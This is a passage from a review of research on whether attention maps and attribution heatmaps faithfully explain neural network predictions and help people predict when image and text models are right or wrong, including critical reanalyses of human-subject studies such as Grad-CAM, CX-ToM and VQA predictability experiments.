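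Softmax tends to produce a few large weights and many tiny ones, so a map usually shows a few dark words on a pale background. In many of these networks, the researchers had to remove many of the tiny weights as well as the large ones before the decision changed. A user looking at the map would think the decision depended on three or four words when it depended on a large part of the text.

Attention weights are never negative, so even a map that marks the right words can't show whether they counted for or against the prediction. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often the most heavily weighted word or image region counted against the model's answer. They removed that word or region and checked the model's confidence in its answer. If confidence rose, the removed part had been evidence against the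 answer, and they counted a violation.

| What the map displays | Restaurant and business reviews (Yelp) | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention weight × its gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Attention weight × size of the gradient, ignoring its sign | 15% | 7% | 25% |

In one example, a model classified a review containing the phrases "good service" and "horrible garbage" as negative. The attention map gave both phrases positive weight, so a user would have to guess that "good service" had counted against that classification. This is easy to guess here, but may not be with a patch of an X-ray.

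The last row of the table suggests that the missing sign is only part of the problem. Multiplying by the size of the gradient cut violations substantially, even though the result is still never negative and so can't show the direction of an effect. It must have cut them by ranking first a different word or region that more often supported the answer.

Liu and colleagues also scored the maps on four common measures of faithfulness, which did not detect the problem. In some models, plain attention had violations in about 40% of cases but still scored well on two of those measures. A developer can truthfully report that a map passed a faithfulness test even when its brightest region often counts against the answer.

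### Where the debate stands

Bibal and colleagues found in 2022 that how well attention explains a prediction depends partly on the task. Attention explained little when a network read a single text, as in judging a review. It explained more when the network had to relate two texts, as in translation, where changing the attention weights made the output much worse.

Since then, researchers have mostly stopped asking whether attention weights are informative and have tried to work out what must be added to make them so. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, note that averaging the weights over all heads of a language model is unreliable. Instead, they delete parts of the input, observe the effects, and use these to learn how much each head's weights should count. The resulting scores are about as accurate as those from methods that need many deletions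 for every new text, and they take much less computation. The attention weights therefore contain information about what the prediction depended on that is lost in the simple average many maps display.

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, extended the old dispute to small models that generate text. Articles, prepositions and punctuation seemed to help these models keep track of context, so the researchers added a bonus to their attention scores, which raised the attention they received by 16% to 24%. GPT-2 and a 1.2-billion-parameter LLaMA model predicted text as well as before. A larger LLaMA model seemed to get slightly worse, and a fourth model had mixed results that roughly cancelled out. Dangal and Shakya conclude that these words and punctuation marks contribute through what their vectors contain,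 and that how much attention they receive matters little. The evidence is modest, since they ran the LLaMA tests with only two random seeds and confirmed the rise in attention only at short distances.

Researchers still disagree about what would count as proof. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) says that most work defines faithfulness only informally, and proposes two conditions. The explanation must predict, within a stated margin, what happens when someone intervenes on the model, and the interventions must be of a kind that occurred in the model's training. Many of the tests above have trouble meeting the second condition, because a network trained only on whole sentences may react oddly to a sentence with a missing word. To limit this problem, Serrano and Smith rescaled the remaining attention weights, and Liu and colleagues averaged over three ways of removing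 a word.

A plain attention map gives a user a rough hint about what mattered to the prediction. If she needs more than that, she should ask whether anyone has checked the map against interventions on the same model.

### Does a sharp map mean a right answer?

Even if the map passes every such check, the user still doesn't know whether the answer is right, because a map can faithfully show how the model reached a wrong answer. Serrano and Smith explicitly count a model as interpretable if its explanation is accurate, even when its output is wrong.

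People may still hope to spot a model's mistakes from the look of its attention map, expecting an answer to be more likely right when the bright area is compact than when it is scattered. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (Mann, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026) calls this the Attention-Confidence Assumption and tests it on LLaVA-1.5, PaliGemma and Qwen2-VL, three models that answer questions about images. The models have between 3 and 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

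The maps showed real attention weights from the answer to the image patches, averaged over heads. The researchers measured each map's entropy and cluster count. Entropy measures how widely the attention spreads, and is low when a few patches receive nearly all of it. The cluster count is the number of separate bright areas beyond the main one, so a map with only one bright area scores zero.

They compared entropy and the cluster count with whether the answer was right on 3,090 questions, which covered the presence of objects, counting, spatial relations and open-ended reasoning. The correlation was −0.012 for entropy and 0.001 for the cluster count, and the confidence intervals rule out anything beyond about 0.05 in either direction. The result was the same for each model separately on a set of 1,000 questions about whether an object was present. This check matters because pooling several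 models and tasks can hide a relationship that holds within each of them.

The models still needed information from the patches they attended to most. When the researchers masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. But this would show that attention had picked out the most important patches only if masking a random 30% lowered accuracy less.

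Attention can thus be necessary for an answer without indicating whether the answer is right. Similarly, a reader has to look at a page to answer a question about it, but where she looks doesn't show whether she has understood it.

Mann and colleagues then looked for subtler signals by training classifiers to tell right answers from wrong ones. A classifier that used 11 features of the attention maps was correct 52% to 55% of the time, barely better than a coin toss. A larger one, which used LLaVA's maps from all 32 layers (18,432 numbers per question), reached an AUROC of 0.725. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The maps therefore contain some evidence about correctness, but no one could pick it out by eye.

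A classifier that read the model's internal vectors did much better, with an AUROC of 0.956 for LLaVA, 0.971 for Qwen2-VL and 0.738 for PaliGemma on the questions about objects. Asking the model the same question ten times and checking how often the answers agreed scored 0.78 to 0.81. When all ten agreed, the answer was right 91% of the time. Agreement between answers is also easier for a user to understand than a heatmap.

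*Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper by largely the same team, covers the same models and repeats the main figures, so it isn't independent confirmation. Two of its results give some reason for caution about the comparison with internal vectors. One simple classifier that used only the last of these vectors reached 0.620, below the 0.725 for attention. For PaliGemma on open-ended questions, the companion paper reports 0.738 for the internal vectors, while the earlier paper reports 0.834. Both papers report the same finding about the shape of the maps.

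The companion paper describes individual failures in more detail. In one, PaliGemma was shown a photograph of a dog on a surfboard, clearly wearing a red collar, and asked whether the dog was wearing one. Its attention had a single focus and was among the most concentrated 15% in the dataset, but it answered "No". In another, the image showed three baseball players and the map had three bright areas, but the model counted four players with 92% confidence.

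About 15% of the wrong answers came with maps that the researchers considered perfect, meaning compact and on the relevant object. Attention was scattered for 22% of the right answers, often on questions such as whether it was a rainy day, where the evidence is spread across the image. Scattered attention is appropriate for such questions, so a user who took it as a sign of error would reject good answers.

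### Why a faithful map can fail to guide trust

With a near-zero correlation, a user gains almost nothing by trusting only the answers with sharp maps. Suppose that a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and that 60% of its maps look sharp whether the answer is right or wrong. She then sees 60 sharp maps, 48 of them with right answers. The answers she trusts are right 80% of the time, the same as if she had trusted every answer without looking at the maps. If instead 75% of the right answers and 25% of the wrong ones had sharp maps, 60 of the 65 sharp maps, or 92%, would belong to right answers. Looking at the maps would then help her, but faithfulness does not guarantee such a difference.

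Besides judging how sharp a map is, a person can check whether the bright area lies on the object in question, which neither entropy nor the cluster count measures. This check also seems to have limits. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) tested a newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on images that contradict common knowledge, such as three-legged animals, altered flags and altered car logos. The model often attended to the right details but still gave the wrong answer, apparently because it relied on what it had memorised about normal animals and flags. A bright patch over an animal's legs is therefore weak evidence that the model counted them correctly.

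These examples don't rule out using a bright patch in the wrong place as a warning that the answer may be wrong. But where attention sinks keep the brightest spot off the object, as in some of the models Zhang and colleagues studied, that warning would appear for right and wrong answers alike.

Some research links a model's errors to its overall attention to the image, which a heatmap usually hides. *Mitigating Hallucination in Vision-Language Models through Barrier-Regulated Adaptive Closed-form Steering* (2026) examined captions that LLaVA-1.5 wrote for 500 images. For every word that named an object, it compared the model's average attention score for the image, before softmax, with whether the object was there. The model was more likely to name an object that wasn't there when this score was low. *HALMES* (2026) uses related measures to detect such errors, including how attention divides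 between the image and the text.

This is compatible with the results of Mann and colleagues, who rescaled every map so that the attention on the image added up to one. Rescaling keeps the shape of the map but discards the total, as does colouring a heatmap from its dimmest patch to its brightest. Two maps can therefore look identical even if one model drew heavily on the image and the other was mostly continuing its own sentence. Users might notice this difference more easily if a number beside the map showed how much of the attention went to the image.

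## Experiments that compare heatmaps with other explanations

People may learn nothing about a model from a faithful heatmap, while a rather unfaithful one may still help them pick the better of two models. To measure how useful heatmaps are, researchers have to compare people who see them with people who see other explanations or none. The experiments below all used attribution heatmaps, so they are only indirect evidence about attention weights.

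### Picking the better network

Some of the best evidence for heatmaps comes from the paper that introduced Grad-CAM. Selvaraju and colleagues compared two networks that recognise objects in photographs, AlexNet and VGG-16, which scored 69.20 and 79.09 on a standard measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 100. They used only photographs that both networks had classified correctly. They showed 54 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, the networks' shared answer and one heatmap from each network, and asked which network seemed more reliable. Ratings ran from −2 to +2, where +2 meant that VGG-16 was clearly more reliable and 0 meant that the two were equally reliable.

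The experiment tested two kinds of map. Guided Backpropagation is a variant of the gradient map that picks out fine detail, such as stripes and ears. VGG-16 got an average rating of 1.00 with this map. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies it by the Grad-CAM heatmap, so that the detail remains only in regions that matter for the class. The average rating with Guided Grad-CAM was 1.27. The workers did not rate the plain Grad-CAM heatmap, the blurry patch of colour that later studies often use.

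The experiment had no group without maps, but this hardly matters because both networks gave the same answers and the workers didn't know which was which. Without maps, they would have had no way to tell the networks apart, so their ratings should have averaged about 0. An average of 1.00 or more is good evidence that maps can contain information about a network's quality and that untrained people can detect it.

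The reason for the workers' ratings is less clear, because they compared only one pair of networks. If VGG-16's maps looked neater, workers who just preferred neat pictures would have given the same ratings, and that preference would mislead people whenever the weaker network had the neater maps. The workers also saw the maps side by side. A user normally sees maps from one model and has to decide how far to trust it, which is harder than choosing between two.

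Another experiment in the same paper gives some support to this doubt. Selvaraju and colleagues took photographs that contained two kinds of object, made a map for each kind, and asked 43 workers which object a map was about. The workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM, where chance would give 50%. They were right only 44% of the time with Guided Backpropagation, because its maps look nearly the same whichever object they explain. Yet workers who compared the networks using Guided Backpropagation still preferred VGG-16 by a full point, so they probably weren't working out why each network had chosen its answer.

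Heatmaps were more clearly useful when Selvaraju and colleagues examined a network themselves. The VGG-16 network they had trained to tell doctors from nurses was right on only 82% of the test images, and its heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles. The researchers checked the training images and found that 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, the network reached 90% on a more balanced test. The maps gave people a good reason to distrust the model, but those people were experts who could check the training data.

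Some later papers on heatmap methods kept the word "trust" but used a much weaker test. *Grad-CAM++* (2017), which modified Grad-CAM, showed 13 people 250 photographs, each with a heatmap from both methods, and asked which map better described the object. The new method scored about 110 and the old one 56, with the remaining third roughly even. The researchers took this as strong evidence that their maps invoke greater trust in the model. *SS-CAM* (2020) repeated the exercise with 10 people and six kinds of map. But in both papers all the maps explained the same network, so there was no difference between models that could affect people's trust, and the votes measured how plausible the maps seemed.

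### Akula and Zhu's experiment

In 2022 Akula and Zhu tested directly whether heatmaps increase trust and reliance. They recruited 180 people from the psychology participant pool at the University of California, Los Angeles, none of whom had a background in computer vision, and assigned them at random to nine groups. If the groups were equal, each had 20 people. Everyone first saw photographs of birds along with VGG-16's answers. One group saw nothing more. Five groups also saw heatmaps, made with CAM, Grad-CAM, LIME, LRP or SmoothGrad. The last three groups saw explanations of other kinds:

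- **TCAV** estimates how much a concept that people understand, such as stripes, matters to a class such as zebra. Someone collects pictures of stripes, and TCAV finds the direction in which the network's internal numbers for those pictures differ from its numbers for random pictures. It then measures how quickly the zebra score changes as the numbers move in that direction.
- **CEM** (Contrastive Explanation Method) identifies a minimal set of features whose presence justifies the answer, and features that must be absent for the answer to stand.
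- **CVE** (Counterfactual Visual Explanations) takes a second image that the model classifies differently and finds a region of it that would change the model's answer if it replaced part of the first image.

For TCAV, the calculation for one image is

S = ∇g(a) · v

where a is the list of internal numbers for the image, g(a) is the score for the class, ∇g(a) is the gradient of that score and v is the direction for the concept. If S is positive, more "stripedness" would raise the zebra score.

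After this introduction, the students predicted which images the model would get right. Akula and Zhu scored these predictions separately for the model's correct answers (justified positive trust) and for its errors (justified negative trust). If VGG-16 identifies 80 of 100 birds correctly, a student who expects 72 of those 80 to be correct and 8 of the other 20 to be wrong scores 90% for positive trust and 40% for negative trust. "Reliance" is proportional to the sum of the two scores, here 130.

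Although this sum is called reliance, it can't show whether heatmaps made students more trusting overall. It rises only if students get better at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. A student who always expects the model to be right scores 100% on positive trust and 0% on negative trust, one who always expects it to be wrong scores the reverse, and one who tosses a coin scores about 50% on each. All three have a sum of about 100%. In general, a student who expects success in a proportion p of cases, whether or not the model is right, gets p + (1 − p) = 1. The two scores could show a general rise in trust if reported separately, because positive trust would go up and negative trust would go down.

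Akula and Zhu report that none of these measures differed significantly between the heatmap groups and the group without explanations. The TCAV and CVE groups scored significantly higher than the heatmap groups. Akula and Zhu conclude that attention cannot be used as an explanation.

The students also rated the explanations on scales from 0 to 9:

| Average rating | Five heatmap methods (lowest to highest) | TCAV | CEM | CVE |
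|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 1.5 to 2.1 | 7.4 | 6.1 | 7.2 |
| Sufficient | 1.1 to 2.4 | 8.1 | 5.95 | 7.9 |
| Right amount of detail | 1.5 to 3.4 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 6.9 |
| Confidence | 2.8 to 4.8 | 4.4 | 4.1 | 5.3 |
| Understandable | 3.1 to 4.5 | 5.4 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
| Accurate | 2.9 to 4.1 | 4.9 | 5.2 | 4.9 |

In Akula and Zhu's experiment, students found heatmaps much less useful than the other explanations. The researchers were surprised to find no significant differences in confidence, understandability or accuracy.

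They ran two further experiments. One resembled the test by Selvaraju and colleagues, but with three networks instead of two: AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, in rising order of reliability. Participants saw explanations alongside images that all three had classified correctly, and rated how reliable each network was. CVE helped most, and TCAV and CEM also helped more than giving no explanation, but none of the heatmaps did. Selvaraju and colleagues had found the opposite, but they used Guided Grad-CAM, which produces different-looking maps from the plain Grad-CAM tested here.

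In the other experiment, participants went through the introduction and the test several times, in case one session was too short to learn from a heatmap. "Reliance" rose over time in every group, but it rose less with heatmaps than with no explanation. If this result held up, it would mean that heatmaps hindered learning. However, Akula and Zhu mention only eight participants, too few to fill nine groups, though they may mean eight per group.

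### How far the conclusion reaches

In the experiment, five kinds of attribution heatmap didn't help students predict how well one network would recognise birds. The students never saw attention weights, so the paper's title, *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, is broader than the experiment can support.

Akula and Zhu wanted to know whether attention maps would help people if the maps were faithful. Jain and Wallace had cast doubt on the faithfulness of attention weights in text models, so Akula and Zhu used photographs and tested image classification, where they considered faithfulness established. They cited the Grad-CAM paper, among others. But in that paper, Selvaraju and colleagues measured the faithfulness of heatmaps, not of attention weights. When they masked patches of an image, the rank correlation between the change in the network's score and the brightness of the map was 0.254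 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for CAM. These correlations were good compared with other methods, but they are modest, so the maps could still be wrong in many places. If the students learned nothing, one possible reason is that the maps contained little useful information.

Akula and Zhu also give no averages, error bars or test statistics for their main result, on justified trust and reliance, so readers can't tell whether the heatmap groups scored the same as the group without explanations or somewhat higher. With 20 people in each of two groups, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which psychologists consider large, and would usually miss a moderate benefit. The satisfaction ratings also suggest that the experiment could miss real differences, since even the gap between the lowest and highest average understandability ratings, 3.1 and 5.5,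 was not significant.

### The same comparison with numbers

In December 2021, Akula, Zhu and six others published a similar experiment that does include figures. Akula, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CX-ToM*, used VGG-16 again, but with everyday photographs from 80 classes instead of birds. They tested 12 non-experts and 5 people with experience in computer vision for each kind of explanation. Participants studied 25 images with the model's answers and, except in one group, explanations. They then saw 8 new images without answers or explanations and had to work out what the model would make of them. The table gives their scores for "justified trust":

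| Explanation | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 ± 2.7% | 28.1 ± 4.1% |
| CAM | 24.0 ± 1.9% | 37.1 ± 3.9% |
| Grad-CAM | 29.2 ± 3.1% | 39.1 ± 2.1% |
| LRP | 31.1 ± 2.5% | 51.1 ± 3.1% |
| SmoothGrad | 37.6 ± 2.9% | 40.7 ± 2.1% |
| SHAP | 40.9 ± 2.0% | not tested |
| LIME | 46.1 ± 1.2% | 42.1 ± 3.1% |
| TCAV | 49.7 ± 3.3% | 55.1 ± 3.3% |
| CVE | 50.9 ± 3.0% | 64.5 ± 3.7% |
| CEM | 51.0 ± 2.1% | 61.1 ± 2.2% |
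| CX-ToM (the researchers' own system) | 72.1 ± 1.1% | 74.5 ± 0.7% |

SHAP, another attribution method, divides the model's score among the parts of the input. The researchers added it later with 12 extra participants.

Akula and colleagues write that attention maps "such as Grad-CAM, CAM, and SmoothGrad" don't differ significantly from no explanation and are therefore ineffective. These claims are hard to reconcile with their results, in which every heatmap scored above no explanation among both non-experts and experts. With LIME, non-experts scored more than twice as high as with no explanation, and within four points of TCAV, which the researchers count as significantly better than no explanation. They describe LIME's output as an attention map elsewhere in the paper, but leave it out of the quoted list.

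Whether the three named maps differ significantly from no explanation depends on what the "±" values mean. The table labels them "std", which normally means standard deviation, a measure of how much individual people's scores varied. They could instead be standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each group's average. We could also ignore them and estimate the uncertainty from the 12 × 8 = 96 answers per group, treating each answer as independent. The next table shows each map's lead over no explanation divided by the standard error of that lead, calculated in each of these three ways. By the usual convention, a result above about 2 is significant.

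| Heatmap (non-experts) | Lead in points | "±" as standard deviation | "±" as standard error | Estimated from 96 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 2.6 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 7.8 | 6.6 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| SmoothGrad | 16.2 | 14.2 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| LIME | 24.7 | 29.0 | 8.4 | 3.7 |

The first reading can't be right if a score is the share of the 8 images that a person got right. Such scores move in steps of 12.5 points, so the scores of a group that averages 21.4% must have a standard deviation of at least 5.7 points, not 2.7. On the other two readings, the researchers' statement is correct for CAM and Grad-CAM but wrong for SmoothGrad. It is wrong for LIME on any reading.

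The scores have other problems. No whole number out of 96 comes to 21.4%, since 20 correct answers would give 20.8% and 21 would give 21.9%. Either some answers were missing or the scoring was more complicated than the paper describes. The scores also don't fit the definition of justified trust that Akula and colleagues give, which is the sum of the positive and negative percentages. Someone with no insight into the model would score about 100% under that definition, but their table lists random guessing at 6.6%. That is close to one in fifteen, so participants probably had to name the model's answer from a list of about 15 classes. This is a reasonable test of whether people understand the model, but it doesn't show whether they know when the model will be wrong.

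Heatmaps also raised the experts' scores, by 9 to 23 points. Each group had only five experts, so no single comparison among them deserves much confidence. The heatmaps also ranked differently in the two pools, with LRP the best for experts and one of the worst for non-experts. Within each pool, every heatmap was compared with the same group that saw no explanations, so if that group happened to be weak, every heatmap would look good.

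The researchers drew a different conclusion, but the most natural reading of the table is still that heatmaps helped people predict the model's behavior, some of them quite a lot, and that concepts and counterfactuals helped at least as much and usually more.

The researchers also asked participants to rate their trust in the model from 0 to 9. The groups that saw CAM, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad reported less trust than the group without explanations, although they had predicted the model's outputs somewhat better. A study that used only the questionnaire or only the prediction test would have missed one of these differences. The heatmaps could have improved understanding and reduced trust by exposing the model's weaknesses, but the researchers didn't test this.

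### Do the two studies agree?

The two studies used the same network and many of the same explanation methods, so each is a partial check on the other. Their findings conflict on several points.

In the 2022 study by Akula and Zhu, students rated TCAV's usefulness at 7.4 and Grad-CAM's at 1.7. In the CX-ToM study, non-experts rated both at 3.2 and LIME at 4.2. The large gap in satisfaction may therefore be specific to the bird photographs or to how the researchers presented the explanations.

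The tests with several networks conflict more directly. Akula and colleagues showed participants AlexNet and ResNet-50, again on images that both networks got right, with four participants for each type of explanation. Those who saw Grad-CAM, CEM or TCAV correctly picked ResNet-50, but those who saw CVE did not. The Grad-CAM users' average confidence was only 2.6 out of 9. In Akula and Zhu's version of the test, CVE was the best explanation and Grad-CAM was no better than no explanation. Such reversals are unsurprising with groups of four.

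Two smaller experiments in the CX-ToM paper more clearly favour concept-based explanations. With ResNet-50, non-experts scored 21.6% with Grad-CAM, 26.9% with LIME and 42.2% with TCAV. With PACNet, a network that adapts its filters to the content of each image, the scores were 15.2%, 22.2% and 40.1%. LIME's good result with VGG-16 apparently didn't extend to these networks. But each non-expert group had four people, each expert group had two, and every group received explanations. The results suggest that TCAV works better than heatmaps on these networks, but they can't show whether heatmaps are better than no explanation.

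An older experiment by the same group had more people per condition and found no benefit from heatmaps. In *X-ToM*, Akula, Liu and colleagues (2019) built a system that finds body parts in photographs and recognises what a person is doing. They split 120 participants into three groups. One saw only the system's answers, one also saw attribution heatmaps, and one had a dialogue in which the system revealed parts of a blurred picture in response to questions. The participants then predicted what the system would detect in new pictures. The heatmap group did no better than the group that saw only answers, while the dialogue group did significantly better.

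This test put heatmaps at a disadvantage. The system could find an arm from the look of the arm, from smaller parts such as the hand, or from the position of the rest of the body. The questions covered all three methods, but a heatmap marks a region without showing which method the system used, so people could hardly use it to predict the system's process. The researchers explain the result in much the same way.

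### Are concepts and counterfactuals better?

In the CX-ToM study, participants scored highest with the researchers' own explanations, called fault-lines, which Akula, Wang and Zhu (2020) had introduced in *CoCoX*. A fault-line is a short list of concepts that would have to be added to an image or removed from it for the model to change its answer. For the answer to change from "goat" to "sheep", for instance, the image would have to gain wool and lose the beard and horns. Non-experts scored 69.1% with fault-lines, and 72.1% when the system also chose which alternative answer to discuss, based on an estimate of what the person already understood.

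This might help because a heatmap over the goat's head doesn't distinguish between the beard, the horns and the shape of the face, or show how the image would have to change for the model to classify it as a sheep. Someone who knows that the model depends on horns can guess how it will classify a hornless goat.

But the comparison was uneven. Akula and colleagues removed noisy concepts and fault-lines by hand, because they couldn't find a way to automate this, and they describe no similar clean-up for the heatmaps. They had also designed fault-lines and used heatmaps as the baseline. The result may still be right, but a test by researchers with no method to promote would be more convincing.

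In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, the paper that introduced TCAV, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) made a related case against heatmaps. They printed a caption, such as "cab", on each of a set of photographs of zebras, taxis and cucumbers, and trained several networks on them, varying how often the caption was wrong. A network could learn to recognise the taxi or just to read the word. To find out which, they removed the captions and checked whether the network still gave the right answers. Unlike in most experiments on explanations, they therefore knew what each network relied on and could check the explanations against it.

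Fifty Mechanical Turk workers then saw heatmaps from two of the networks. Half the maps came from SmoothGrad and half from another gradient-based method, Integrated Gradients. For each class and type of map, a worker looked at four images with their heatmaps and rated how important the picture and the caption had been to the network. Workers correctly identified which had mattered more only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For taxis, both networks had relied more on the picture, but workers either thought the caption mattered more or saw no difference.

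The workers' confidence is at least as worrying. They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so a user in their position could not rely on her confidence to judge whether she had misread the map. Also, whenever one of the two types of map led workers to the right conclusion, the other did not.

This is good evidence that people can misread heatmaps even in a simple case, but it doesn't show whether TCAV would help them more. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues compared the workers' judgements with TCAV's numerical scores, which closely matched the correct answer, but they don't report showing those scores to anyone. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (2022), an overview of the field, nevertheless states that users almost always identified the right source when they had TCAV scores. People given the scores may well do so, since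 a TCAV score nearly states the answer. The test would also favour TCAV, because someone had already chosen "picture" and "caption" as the concepts to test. In practice nobody may think of the right concept beforehand, whereas a heatmap can draw attention to something unexpected, as it did with the nurses' hairstyles.

An AI system can also explain its advice by showing similar examples. In *Reassuring, Misleading, Debunking*, Humer, Hinterreiter and colleagues (2022) compared several explanations in a task where people used an AI system's advice to judge mushrooms. Similar examples improved decisions most, and Grad-CAM heatmaps were less useful than the researchers had expected. In *Effects of Explainable Artificial Intelligence on trust and human behavior*, Leichtmann, Humer and colleagues found that mushroom pickers who had explanations made better decisions and trusted the AI more appropriately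 than those without. But participants saw heatmaps and examples together, so the heatmaps may have contributed little to the improvement.

Humer and colleagues found that the effects varied from mushroom to mushroom. Explanations worked best when they gave people a reason to doubt the AI's wrong answers or trust its correct ones. A nearby example can do this fairly directly, because people can see that their mushroom doesn't look like the ones the model is comparing it to. A heatmap shows them which part of the mushroom mattered, but they still have to work out whether that part supports the model's answer.

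## Experiments in which people predict a model's mistakes

In visual question answering, a model answers a question about a photograph, such as "What color is the umbrella?", in a word or two. Models for this task usually have an attention layer that weighs the regions of the photograph, so researchers can show people real attention weights. The networks in the bird experiments had no such layer.

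Researchers can use visual question answering to test directly whether attention maps help people predict when a model will be right. They show a person the photograph, the question and the map, and ask whether the model will answer correctly. They hide the model's answer because the person could otherwise check it against the photograph.

### Learning one model's habits

Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018), in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, asked 280 Mechanical Turk workers to predict the mistakes of a visual question answering (VQA) model and collected 28,000 responses. The experiment grew out of an earlier version in *It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017), by largely the same team. The model, from 2016, chose among 1,000 possible answers and scored 62% on a standard set of questions, on which people score 83%.

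Before they had any training, people overestimated the model. In the 2017 version, 88 people predicted whether it would succeed or fail on 1,000 questions. They expected success 75% of the time, but the model succeeded 62% of the time. Their predictions were right 59.9% of the time, slightly less often than if they had always predicted success. The published figures imply that they expected success on about 79% of the questions the model got right and about 70% of those it got wrong, so they could barely tell the two apart. They were particularly overoptimistic about counting.

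In the main experiment, each worker saw a single question paired with 100 photographs, 50 for training and 50 for the test. The experiment used seven questions, including "Is it raining?" and "How many people are there?". Some workers predicted whether the model would be right (failure prediction), and others predicted its exact answer. Some workers received feedback after every guess during training, but nobody received any during the test.

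| | Failure prediction | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Same guess every time | 58.29% (always "correct") | 31.43% (the model's most common answer to that question) |
| People without feedback | 62.66% | 21.27% |
| People with feedback | 75.75% | 51.11% |

Fifty examples with feedback raised people's accuracy by about 13 points at predicting whether the model would fail and by about 30 points at predicting its answer. People had more to learn in the second task, partly because the researchers had paired the questions with random photographs, so people often had to guess the model's answer to a question about something that wasn't in the picture, such as the colour of an umbrella.

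Workers who received feedback learned the model's habits. It usually answered "no" to "Is it raining?", whatever the weather. When asked the time, it gave answers like "daytime" and never a clock time. It estimated the number of people roughly, from the general layout of the scene. Workers could learn these habits without knowing how the model works internally.

The researchers also tried making the habits easier to see during training, by showing people groups of 4 to 16 photographs for which the model had given the same answer. These people guessed the model's answer more often during training than people who saw single photographs (68.7% against 49.3%), but did worse on the test (41.6% against 51.1%). Making a model look easy to understand can therefore leave people less able to predict its answers.

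Other groups saw one of three explanations before each guess. The first was an attention map of the model's real weights over both the photograph and the words of the question. The second was a Grad-CAM heatmap for the model's most confident answer. The third was a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers, without naming the answers.

None of these explanations made a statistically significant difference to either task, whether the researchers showed them alongside feedback in both phases, only during training, or only during the test to people who had received no feedback. In the 2017 version, people who saw explanations were slightly worse at naming the model's answer.

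### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

The researchers divided the 28,000 responses among many conditions, so few people took part in each. In the 2017 version, 14 people did each task with each kind of explanation, two for each of the seven questions. The 2018 paper doesn't give the number, but 280 people divided among about 20 combinations of task, feedback and explanation is also about 14 each.

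Fourteen people who each see 50 test photographs make 700 predictions in total. If every prediction were independent, the difference between two such groups would have a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points. But some people are better at the task than others, and some of the seven questions are harder. If people's underlying accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, which is an assumption but not an extreme one, the margin grows to about 9 points.

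The researchers would therefore probably have noticed if attention maps had improved failure prediction by 13 points, as feedback did. The experiment can't rule out a benefit of 3 or 5 points, which could still be worth having, or a small harm.

The confidence bars were unlikely to have an effect because they contained little usable information. The researchers trained a small neural network to predict the model's failures from its five highest confidence values, and it was right only 61% of the time. A network given the model's confidence in all 1,000 answers was right 81% of the time.

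Heatmaps may contain evidence about a model's mistakes that people don't manage to extract. A network that used the question and the Grad-CAM heatmap predicted failures with 73% accuracy, compared with 65% for one that used the question and ordinary image features. These networks learned from tens of thousands of examples and the workers from 50, so comparing their accuracy with the workers' isn't fair.

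When the researchers tried the tasks themselves, they found it easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations. One worker who had seen explanations commented that the model could be looking at "the right spot" and still not guess correctly.

### Why people misread the maps

Ray, Cogswell and colleagues (2021), in *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions for VQA Models*, found that attention maps often mislead people by marking the relevant part of the photograph even when the model's answer is wrong. People expect a right answer when the map covers the region they would have looked at themselves.

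Ray and colleagues found that the relevance of the regions a model attended to gave people almost no help in predicting whether its answer would be correct. The researchers measured how closely the model's attention maps resembled maps of the regions that people had used to answer questions about the same images. The average score was 0.32 when the model was right and 0.31 when it was wrong. People correctly predicted whether the model was right 57.18% of the time without attention maps and 56.87% of the time with them.

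For this model, at least, the location of the bright area was no more useful than its compactness, the only property measured in the 2026 tests of attention and correctness. An online demo by the same researchers, *Attention and Error Map Visualization*, includes a case where the attention falls on a glass of orange juice but the model still answers "no". Some models also answer correctly while focusing on irrelevant regions, as *Multimodal rationales for explainable visual question answering* notes.

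As with the tumour scans, a map can show that the model found the right part of the image, but not that it interpreted that part correctly. People rarely get an umbrella's colour wrong once they have found the umbrella, so someone who judges the model by human standards will assume that a model that found the umbrella also got its colour right.

Ray and colleagues tried to improve attention maps by training an extra part of the network to generate maps that resembled human attention. These generated maps did not show the weights the model used to answer. They marked relevant regions more often than the model's ordinary attention did, but almost regardless of whether the answer was right. The maps from the best-chosen attention head looked less human overall but were more informative, because their relevance depended more on whether the model was right.

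Like sharpness, relevance helps only to the extent that it differs between right and wrong answers. Suppose that half of the model's answers are right, and that a person predicts success whenever the map looks relevant. Let r be the share of right answers with relevant maps and w the share of wrong answers with relevant maps. Then

accuracy = ½r + ½(1 − w) = 50% + (r − w)/2

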